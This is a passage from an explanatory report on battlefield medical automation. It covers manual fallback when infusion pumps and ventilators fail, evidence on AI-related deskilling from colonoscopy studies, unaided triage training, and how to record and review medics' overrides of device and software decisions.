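A spare ventilator would free that person, but setting it up takes skill. In *Qualitative and quantitative evaluation of the usability of transport ventilators*, 34 operators with an average of 21 months of anesthesia training failed 3.0 to 10.9 percent of tasks, depending on the model. Most failures happened because they couldn't work out how to begin, even with assistance. On one model, about half of the failures involved connecting the hoses. The medic should therefore start with the bag, then have someone else squeeze it while the medic sets up the spare.

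For A, the medic can hang the fluid above the arm so that it flows in by gravity. Many pumps pinch the tubing shut when they stop, so the medic may have to take the tubing out of the pump first. A roller clamp on the tubing controls the flow. At 20 milliliters a minute, the bag should lose 100 milliliters every five minutes, which the medic can check against the marks on the bag.

A gravity drip works without electricity, but it has no limits or alarms. If the clamp slips open, casualty A could receive the whole bag. Gravity is also a poor substitute for a norepinephrine pump, because a small change in flow can make a large difference to blood pressure. If the casualties have to lie low in a vehicle or a trench, there may be nowhere high enough to hang the bag, and someone will have to squeeze it.

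To continue the treatment, the medic also needs to know what the pump has already given. If the screen is dead, the medic can't read this from the device, so a paper casualty card should list A's target, latest pressure, pump rate, total fluid and drugs, with the time. In the bleeding example, a card last updated at minute 20 would list 1,100 milliliters, but A had received 1,900 by minute 30. The faster the pump runs, the more often someone has to update the card. Paper cards also get lost or left unfinished. Volunteers interviewed for *A qualitative assessment of Ukraine’s trauma system during the Russian conflict* complained of incomplete handwritten notes that didn't follow patients from one place of care to the next.

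Spare batteries prevent many takeovers, but they are heavy. If one battery runs B's ventilator for four hours, 72 hours of care would require 18 batteries, or fewer with a way to recharge them. If only one charged battery is left and it fits both devices, it should usually go to B's ventilator. The medic can set A's drip by hand and check it every few minutes, but B needs someone squeezing the bag the whole time.

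## Does reliance erode triage skill, and what preserves it?

If casualty C's triage software stops working, the medic has to sort the casualties without it, and may do this less well after months of reading categories off a phone. Losing unaided ability through reliance on automation is called deskilling. It would weaken any arrangement of authority that depends on the medic to catch errors or take over.

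### How a medic could lose the skill

If a medic triages badly without the software, the skill may have faded from lack of practice. A new medic who trained with the software from the first day may never have learned to sort casualties alone. Another medic may still have the skill but no longer use it, for example by glancing at the software's category for a casualty instead of feeling the casualty's belly.

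| Cause | How to test for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The skill has faded | Test medics unaided before they get the software and again months later, alongside medics who never get it | Regular unaided practice |
| The medic never learned it | Train some new medics with the software and some without, then test them all unaided | Teach unaided triage first |
| The medic has stopped using it | Turn the software off, tell the medic, and see whether the score recovers at once | Prompts that make the medic examine the casualty |

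Medics with the same low score may therefore need different remedies. A triage course would do little for a medic who can already triage but needs a reason to look up from the phone.

### A drop in polyp detection

The best direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to detect polyps. The centers switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The study compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the centers introduced the AI.

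The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterward. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

The researchers looked back at existing records, and other things changed over the period those records covered. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The records didn't show how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they may have worked faster. The largest drops came at the two centers with the highest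 starting rates, where rates might have fallen somewhat by chance anyway. But the later patients included more men and more people under sedation, both of which would normally raise the detection rate.

If AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to help. They probably hadn't forgotten how to find adenomas, since they had an average of almost 28 years' experience and that much skill is unlikely to disappear in three months. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that fit with less careful searching. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

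Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. They suggest that doctors with a reliable AI spend less effort spotting polyps and more exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. In a separate letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who may learn to wait for the AI's markings and never develop an expert's way of searching.

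### Studies that found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
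| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the results were adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. They suggest that the Polish drop may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be only partly reassuring for a medic, because software in the field fails suddenly, while the medic is still in the habit of relying on it.

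The Norwegian results don't rule out some loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced group had gained about 17 months of practice since the first phase, which could have hidden a decline. And every doctor had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so it can't show what happens to people who learn with AI from the start.

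A Japanese study conflicts more directly with the Polish one, because AI stayed in use throughout. Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), analyzed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a center with AI in half of its examination rooms, and found that detection without AI didn't decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and didn't assign patients at random. As Pedersen and colleagues note, three years is also long enough for doctors to improve with experience, which could conceal some loss of skill.

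A short-term drop therefore seems possible, but nobody has shown a lasting loss in people who already had the skill. No published study appears to have measured whether AI weakens medics' triage skill. Colonoscopy is also an imperfect guide to triage, because the doctors in the Polish and Japanese studies examined patients without AI throughout, while a medic in peacetime may sort casualties only during exercises.

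### How quickly medics lose skills without AI

Medics lose skills in peacetime even without relying on automation. The U.S. military calls this the Walker Dip, and the Military Health System's *Avoiding the Walker Dip* (2026) lists training and deployments among the ways to prevent it.

Triage knowledge can fade within weeks. Ghazanfar, Fares and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Knowledge Retention in Military Personnel After Training Courses*, tested 456 members of the United Arab Emirates' armed forces who had just learned sieve triage, a quick method of sorting casualties on the battlefield. The average score fell from 96.8 immediately after the course to 87.4 after 30 days and 76.1 after 60. Of the participants, 80 percent were soldiers and only about 1 percent were paramedics, so trained medics might retain more. The questions also changed each time, so harder questions could explain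 part of the drop.

*MEDIC Training 2000* (Abbott, Byers and colleagues, 2000), a U.S. Army study, gave medics a hands-on test of casualty assessment, the skill closest to triage. Only 46 percent of experienced medics passed. Among new medics, 38 percent of those from the traditional course passed, compared with 65 percent of those from an experimental course of the same length that emphasized practical exercises more. Medics and their supervisors agreed that daily work at a base didn't involve lifesaving skills. These results are more than 25 years old, but they show that on-the-job experience doesn't preserve a skill medics rarely use at work.

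Procedural skills fade too. Kraemer, Lopreiato and colleagues (2024), in *Retention of En Route Cricothyroidotomy Skills in Novice Providers*, retested novices who had learned to open an airway through the front of the neck in a simulated evacuation helicopter. To pass, they had to finish within 40 seconds and complete at least nine of ten steps. Seven of 22 passed after six months and two of 14 after a year. Another ten had a short refresher several months before their test at two years, and six passed. The researchers recommend a refresher at least every six months, but most of those tested at six months had already fallen below the standard. A review of airway training for military medics, *Skill fade in military medical training*, reports that emergency skills start to fade after about eight weeks.

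Any study of AI and triage has to account for this ordinary decline. Suppose medics average 97 after a course, and those without the software average 76 two months later, as in the Emirati study. If those with the software average 70, a study that tested only them would find a loss of 27 points, of which the software caused only 6. The software might also slow the decline, if seeing its categories reminded medics of the rules.

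The researchers should also record the medic's score for each casualty in order. *Procedural skill retention and decay*, a review of many studies, warns against confusing retained skill with skill relearned during the test. A medic who sorts the first three casualties badly and the next seven well may have a respectable average, but in a real failure the early mistakes would already have harmed the first three people.

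### Keeping up unaided practice

Exercises may affect triage skill more than real use of the software does. If a unit holds four mass-casualty exercises a year and leaves the software on in all of them, its medics get no unaided triage practice, even if they have never used the software in war. Turning it off for two of the four would restore some practice with little downside. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with AI off, but they report no trial of this.

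The evidence for frequent practice in general is better. In *Low Frequency, High Complexity*, people trained to full proficiency on a heart ultrasound simulator scored 41 percent lower after six months without practice. Monthly practice then reduced the shortfall to 19 percent. In the Army study, experienced medics improved on all four lifesaving skills only at Fort Hood, where the researchers had introduced a hands-on training program. Because only one post had the program, the study can't separate its effect from that of other differences, such as more committed commanders. Supervisors said lack of command support was the main barrier to training.

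*Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation* recommends short, frequent sessions while a skill is still good and much more intensive training once someone has lost it. For triage, a unit could start with a ten-minute drill each month in which medics sort a few written or simulated casualties without software. The monthly interval is a guess based on other skills, and the unit should shorten it if scores still fall between drills.

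Having medics enter their own category before they see the software's would give them practice without extra exercises, as well as discouraging automatic approval. Medics would see at once where the software disagreed, but the software can be wrong, so an instructor who knows the right answer should be present in training. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say that techniques that force people to think for themselves might help, but they call for trials. Having medics answer first could delay warnings, so it suits training and quiet periods better than the first minutes after a blast.

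Clinical rotations in a hospital or ambulance service let medics practice on real patients. *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses* gives a hint that such practice helps. Knowledge scores differed significantly between testing intervals among nurses on general wards but not among nurses in critical care, who are more likely to need CPR. The study couldn't track how individual nurses' skills changed, and critical care nurses may differ in other ways. A rotation also has to let medics rank patients themselves. A medic who spends a month in an emergency department where software does the ranking may get little practice at it.

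### Exercises with failed and misleading software

A medic who has practiced triage without software may still freeze when the software fails halfway through. Instructors can prepare medics for this during exercises by turning off the screen without warning after the software has sorted some of the casualties. The medic then has to decide which of the software's categories to keep and which casualties to examine again.

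Medics need a separate exercise for wrong advice, because the screen looks normal when the software is wrong. Instructors could have the software label one casualty in a group of ten "delayed" even though that casualty is bleeding and has a sign the medic would find on examination, such as a swollen belly. They could then record which category the medic chose and whether the medic found the sign. A medic who felt the belly but misjudged it needs medical teaching. If the medic never touched the casualty, the training needs to address the habit of skipping the examination.

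Most of the advice in these exercises should be right, or medics would learn to reject good advice too. Instructors should therefore count both how often medics accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice, and include some sessions with no planted fault. Cole and colleagues recommend that the military train medical staff to work as a team with AI, but their article has no data on whether such training preserves skill.

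### A minimum standard before using the device

A unit could require medics to pass an unaided test before they use the software or a closed-loop controller alone. Until recently, nobody had defined proficient performance for many of the skills involved, according to Mayo Clinic's *SD3 Education Research Study*. Patel's *Military-Civilian Partnership to Advance Standards of Performance* presents pass marks for 21 combat medical skills, based on simulations with about 40 people for most skills.

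Two of these skills would matter if the medic had to take over from a machine: managing a ventilator, which has a pass mark of 77 percent, and giving drugs that raise blood pressure, which has a pass mark of 82 percent. Emergency medical technicians and paramedics had a median score of 71.4 percent on the critical steps of the test for giving these drugs, so the typical one would have failed. But the pass marks need careful interpretation, because the one for giving whole blood in the field is about the same as the experts' average, so many experts would fail too. Triage isn't among the 21 skills, and Patel says the next priority is to measure how fast the skills fade.

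A triage test would need enough casualties to be fair. If passing meant sorting eight out of ten correctly, a good medic who is right 80 percent of the time would fail about one test in three. A weak medic who is right 60 percent of the time would pass about one in six. Patel cites research suggesting that reliable scores in simulations may require more than 20 scenarios.

Units should keep separate scores for work with and without the software, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend, because a combined score can hide a loss of unaided skill. Suppose medics sorted 80 percent of casualties correctly before they had the software, and now sort 90 percent correctly with it but only 60 percent without it. If they use the software for nine casualties out of ten, their combined score is 87 percent, which the unit's commander would see as an improvement.

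The unit should give a medic who fails more training before deployment, or pair them with someone who has passed. Taking the software away during a battle would probably harm casualties, since weak medics may be the ones it helps most. In the Norwegian study, only the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI.

### Skills that medics could let go

Supporters of automation can argue that some skills are no longer worth the training time. If each of Patel's 21 skills needed a one-hour refresher twice a year, every medic would spend 42 hours a year on refreshers, before any triage practice. Van de Sande and colleagues compare reliance on AI to reliance on calculators and autopilots. Medics' unaided skill may also be worth less than it seems. *An observational study of combat medics* reports that recent reviews found poor adherence to casualty care guidelines, including badly placed tourniquets,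 although nobody knows how much of this comes from lack of knowledge and how much from battlefield conditions.

Even a real loss of skill can be worth accepting if the software helps enough. Let g be the software's gain in accuracy while it works, l the loss in unaided accuracy that reliance causes, and p the share of casualties whom the medic has to sort without it. The software improves average accuracy if:

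(1−p)g > p·l

Suppose medics sort 80 percent of casualties correctly before they get the software and 88 percent with it, but only 74 percent without it after months of reliance. Accuracy is then 8 points higher than before when the software is available and 6 points lower when it is not, so the software does more good than harm unless it is unavailable for more than 57 percent of casualties. If new medics never learn to sort casualties and are right only 50 percent of the time without the software, the loss is 30 points and the limit falls to 21 percent.

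But this average assumes failures are spread evenly, whereas jamming could cut off every medic in a unit during its worst battle. The formula also counts only triage errors, so it would leave out casualty B's death if the ventilator stopped and nobody nearby could squeeze the bag.

Software might also teach, which would make l negative. The colonoscopy studies offer only limited support for this, because the doctors who most needed to learn showed no clear benefit without the AI. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did better while the AI was on but showed no significant improvement once it was gone. In Japan, doctors who already detected many adenomas kept improving in their unaided work, while those who detected few showed no significant change.

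Medics could reasonably stop practicing a skill if they can manage without it when the machine fails and don't need it to notice the machine's mistakes. They could stop practicing the arithmetic for a burn patient's hourly fluids if they carry a printed table. They could also spend less time learning to fine-tune a ventilator's oxygen, since a fixed setting will usually do until help arrives. They would still need to know how to squeeze a ventilation bag, find a pulse, check a needle and examine a casualty for hidden bleeding.

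Triage itself could be divided in this way. The software could follow small changes in vital signs over several hours, which is hard for a medic with three casualties. The medic would keep practicing a quick method such as sieve triage, on which the Emirati soldiers averaged almost 97 right after the course. Two months later their scores had dropped by more than 20 points, so even this simpler skill would need regular drills with the software off.

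## What to record when a medic overrides

A unit can find a faulty pump or a fading skill only if somebody records what the machine did and how the medic responded. Suppose casualty A's blood pressure reads 54 mmHg and the pump doubles its rate from 60 to 120 milliliters a minute. The medic finds A's left arm swollen around the needle, a sign that fluid is collecting under the skin, and stops the pump. At least three people may want a record of this, and each needs different information.

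The surgeon who receives A needs to know which fluids and drugs A has had, how much, when, and what is still running. A list of 300 rate changes would get in the way. An engineer looking for a fault needs that list, along with the signal quality, the software version and every alarm. Someone reviewing the medic's decision needs to know what was on the screen, what the medic found on A's arm and what else the medic was doing at the time. Without a note of the swollen arm, the engineer's list would show that the medic turned off the fluid while the pressure was low and the pump was working, but not why.

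U.S. military trauma records serve patient care and performance improvement, according to the guideline *Documentation Requirements for Combat Casualty Care*. They are much more useful to surgeons than to engineers working on automated care.

### What the pump can log by itself

The log that the IEC standard requires would include A's target, pump rate and pressure. The manufacturer bases the log's detail and length on the device's hazards. Storage shouldn't be a problem for A's pump, because one row a minute for 72 hours makes 4,320 rows, which at 200 bytes each would take up less than a megabyte.

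The manufacturer may log either the rate the software sets or the amount the pump delivers. If A's line kinks, the log of the set rate could show 120 milliliters a minute while almost nothing gets through. Logging both would reveal the blockage but not the displaced needle, because in that case the pump delivered the fluid, but to the wrong place.

FDA suggests a longer list to help find the root cause of a failure or an injury. It includes mode switches, the number of clinician interventions and anything users enter on the device. A count of interventions isn't enough to find the cause, because seven interventions could mean that the medic corrected seven bad doses or pressed a sticky button seven times. The log should therefore record the time and action of each one.

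For systems that connect several devices, FDA refers manufacturers to *Medical devices and medical systems* (2022), a forensic logging standard from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation. The standard compares the logger to a "black box recorder" that helps investigators confirm whether the equipment worked as intended. It covers recording, storage and playback, but not the clinical management of patients. A log that met the standard could therefore show that A's pump was working without recording why the medic stopped it.

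Recording can also interfere with treatment. *DataLogger*, from the MD PnP Program, which researches how to connect medical devices, reports a ventilator that failed when another system requested data for the patient's health record. Before anyone connects a logger to casualty B's ventilator, its maker should test that the ventilator keeps working when the logger crashes or sends too many requests.

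The devices' clocks also have to be synchronized. If the clock on A's pump is three minutes ahead of the medic's phone, the combined record could show the medic reporting a displaced needle before the pressure fell, even if the pressure fell first.

### What the casualty card leaves out

DD Form 1380 is the official American record of prehospital care, a card that first responders fill in by hand and attach to the casualty. The Joint Trauma System's *Instructions*, updated in July 2025, explain every field. The card has space for injuries, vital signs and the name, volume, route and time of each fluid. It has no field for a pump's target, a category suggested by software or advice the medic rejected, so the medic could write these only under "Notes".

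BATDOK, the record-keeping program on medics' phones, collects more data automatically. AFRL's *BATDOK* describes decision-support tools and touch buttons for logging treatments, but mentions no field for recording that a medic rejected a tool's advice. Adding one to the joint version, BATDOK-J, looks practical because developers made overnight fixes during a 21-day trial with soldiers (McGovern, 2025, *Inside BATDOK-J's Soldier touchpoint*).

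The table compares what the two logging documents list with what the card captures.

| Information | IEC requirement | FDA suggestion | Casualty card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pump's target and rate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switch to fallback mode | Not listed | Yes | No |
| Medic's use of the controls | Not listed | Yes | No |
| Fluid squeezed in by hand | Not listed | If the medic enters it | Yes |
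| Reason for an override | Not listed | If the medic enters it | Only as a note |

No single record is enough, and the casualty card is often not filled in. *From Paper to Digital Medical Documentation in the Field*, an article on Israel's digital casualty card, cites a finding that only 24 of 363 eligible American casualties in Afghanistan in 2013 and 2014 had a completed card. In Gaza in 2014, 82 of 704 Israeli casualties reached hospital with any record of earlier care. Evacuation crews had made most of those records, so fewer came from the point of injury.

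Replacing paper notes with an app may not help much if the medic still has to enter everything. *Implementation of major trauma app* compared paper and app records on 37 items of information. On average, the paper records were 65.1 percent complete and the app records 69.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But the least complete paper record had 13.5 percent of the items, compared with 48.6 percent for the least complete app record.

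Another approach is to ask medics to record less. Ukraine now lets combat medics record the drugs they give on a simplified Wounded Soldier Card instead of civilian forms, according to Judicial-Legal Newspaper's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine Introduced an Electronic Outpatient Journal*. American researchers want devices to do more of the recording, and *Demonstrating Tactical Combat Casualty Care in Simulated Environments* sets out a plan to collect data for that purpose in simulations. But a demonstration of BATDOK exposed a need for more accurate sensors and more automatic data transfer, according to GarciaCordero, Singh and Hochevar (2026) in *FT Belvoir Joint Training Event Modernizes Battlefield Care with Integrated Tech Demonstration*.

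### A sample entry for casualty A

An override record for A could combine automatic data with one tap from the medic. All the figures here are invented.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14 | Automatic |
| Reading | 54 mmHg from cuff, good signal; target 65 | Automatic |
| What the system did | Raised rate from 60 to 120 mL a minute | Automatic |
| What the medic did | Stopped pump at 02:16; restarted it at 02:20 | Automatic |
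| Reason | "Needle or line" | One tap |
| Treatment outside the pump | New needle in right arm; 250 mL by hand | Medic, when free |
| Outcome at 02:35 | 62 mmHg; pump at 80 mL a minute | Automatic |
| Later finding | Left arm swollen; part of the 1,300 mL pumped by 02:16 went there | Medic or next caregiver |

The pump should stop as soon as the medic presses the button, then display a prompt for the reason. If the medic doesn't answer, the prompt should disappear and the entry should read "not given". Four large buttons would cover most reasons: "needle or line", "bad reading", "casualty changed" and "physician's order". A fifth, "other", would let the medic explain later.

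The last row matters to the surgeon, who would otherwise assume that all 1,300 milliliters had reached A's bloodstream. The outcome row alone can't show whether the override was right. A's pressure rose afterward, but the extra 250 milliliters may have raised it, and in other cases a patient may do badly even after a good decision.

For casualty C, the entry would include the category the triage software suggested, the vital signs it was based on and the category the medic chose. It should also show whether the medic rejected the suggestion or nobody saw it. If the phone was in the medic's pocket when C's suggested category changed, the lack of a response wasn't an override.

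Only a little of this belongs on the paper card, and the rest can stay in the log. For A, the medic could write "0216 L arm needle out, new R arm 0220, 1,300 mL pumped, part into L arm, plus 250 by hand".

### What doctors' reasons reveal

Hospitals have for years used software that warns doctors about a prescription and records whether they override the warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. The study reports that override rates have stayed high for 20 years, with early findings of 58 to 95 percent and more recent ones of 91 to 96 percent. When most alerts are false, overriding them can become a habit that carries over to the real ones, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*.

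Reviewers have to look at the patients to learn how many overrides were right, because an override rate doesn't show this. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts from 2020 to 2024 that warned that a patient's genes might make the body slow to clear certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 percent. They overrode 60 percent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and only about 4 percent when the patient hadn't. This suggests that they were responding to the patient's history and not dismissing alerts at random. It doesn't prove that they were right, because a patient can tolerate a drug once and still come to harm later.

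Recorded reasons can be just as hard to interpret. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243 and had to choose a reason from a list. In 650 of the overrides, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". These reasons describe what the clinician intended to do next, so a reviewer would have to check the patient's record to find out whether it happened. Clinicians also typed 98 comments, in which some said that they disagreed with the advice or that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug.

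The buttons a medic uses to give a reason for an override should name what the medic found, because "bad reading" gives an engineer something to investigate and "will check casualty" doesn't. A medic in a hurry may press the nearest button, so reviewers should compare the reason with the rest of the log. If the medic tapped "bad reading" but never moved the cuff or took another blood pressure reading, the reason may be wrong.

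Many overrides of the same kind can expose a design fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to make hospital staff check a newly admitted patient's medications, but it also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Another alert, about suicide risk, relied on old diagnoses such as depression instead of the reason for admission. Similarly, if medics in several units keep tapping "bad reading" with one model of cuff, the problem is more likely to be the cuff than the medics.

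### When only refusals need a reason

The Army's burn software made users explain their decision only when they refused its recommendation. A rule like this makes it easier to agree. Agreeing may also look safer, since a medic who follows the software writes no justification that others could criticize.

Suppose medics receive 1,000 triage recommendations, 100 of them wrong. They override 50 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. Their unit then requires a reason for each override, and overrides of both kinds fall by 40 percent. The medics now override 30 wrong recommendations and 27 right ones, so they miss 70 errors instead of 50. The log contains 57 overrides instead of 95 and none of the 70 missed errors, so a commander could easily take the drop for progress.

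To find those, reviewers have to examine accepted advice too. In this example, medics accepted 943 recommendations, of which 7.4 percent were wrong. A random sample of 39 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. If only 1 percent were wrong, reviewers would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. They should sample at random as well as investigate deaths, because deaths alone can't show how often the same decision did no harm. Sampling works well for triage, because surgeons later learn whether C was bleeding, but less well for A's fluid, because nobody may ever know the best rate.

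The software could instead ask medics to tap an option when they accept its decision too, such as "examined" or "not examined". That would remove the advantage of agreeing, but a medic who expected criticism would have a reason to tap "examined" every time. It would also be unworkable for a pump that changes its rate every minute.

Delayed debriefing lets medics explain an override after they have finished treating the casualty. American medics can already complete an after-action form after a mission, with more detail than the card allows. But by then a medic may have forgotten why they stopped A's pump, or may know that A died and remember the decision differently. A reviewer could replay what was on the screen and ask for the medic's explanation before revealing the outcome. The record should show that the explanation was given later. Debriefing every decision would take too long, so units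 could use sampling and discuss some accepted recommendations alongside the overrides.

Neither remedy works if medics are afraid to be honest. Records made for patient care can also reach people the medic didn't have in mind. During an exercise in early 2026, the Army turned BATDOK-J data into near-real-time information on injuries and supplies for unit leaders, according to the U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC advances MEDLOG visibility with BATDOK-J integration*. This helps a commander send blood where it is needed, but the same connection could show a medic's reasons for an override to the officer who writes the medic's evaluation.

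A unit could send commanders the treatment and supply data but let only medical reviewers see the medic's reasons for overriding. Good-faith protection should cover a medic who accepted bad advice as well as one who refused good advice, or one choice would again be safer for the medic. It shouldn't cover falsified entries, and reviewers should still be able to require more training for a medic who keeps making the same dangerous mistake. The facts of A's treatment have to stay in the medical record regardless of how the reasons are handled.

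### Lost and captured records

If casualty A leaves on a vehicle and the medic keeps the pump for someone else, the aid station gets the paper card but not the pump's log. The pump should therefore copy a summary to the medic's phone and, if possible, to a small tag on A. The paper card is still worth carrying. The Defense Health Agency's *DHA-PI 6040.01* (2017) keeps it in use until the Defense Department has fielded an electronic version everywhere, and allows it afterward when necessary.

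A captured record can help an enemy. The casualty card carries a name, a unit and the time of injury. Its roster number can also help identify the person, since it consists of their initials and the last four digits of their Social Security number. An enemy who captured a phone holding records for forty casualties could also learn how badly a unit had suffered, and where, if the entries included locations.

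AFRL says that BATDOK works without a network and sends encrypted data when it has one. Encryption in transit doesn't protect the records stored on a lost phone, so those need to be encrypted too. But if the medic is hurt and nobody else has the password, the next person can't read A's treatment record. It would be better to keep the current drugs, rates and totals readable on the pump and lock the names and history. The phone could erase its detailed log after a hospital confirms receipt. Erasing it sooner, or on a timer, could destroy the only copy while the radio is jammed.

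Lost logs also distort what reviewers learn. Logs are most likely to disappear in the worst fighting, when cold, movement and jamming cause the most faults, so the surviving ones may make both the devices and the medics look better than they were. Reviewers should count the missing logs for each operation and shouldn't treat a gap in A's record as evidence that the medic did nothing.
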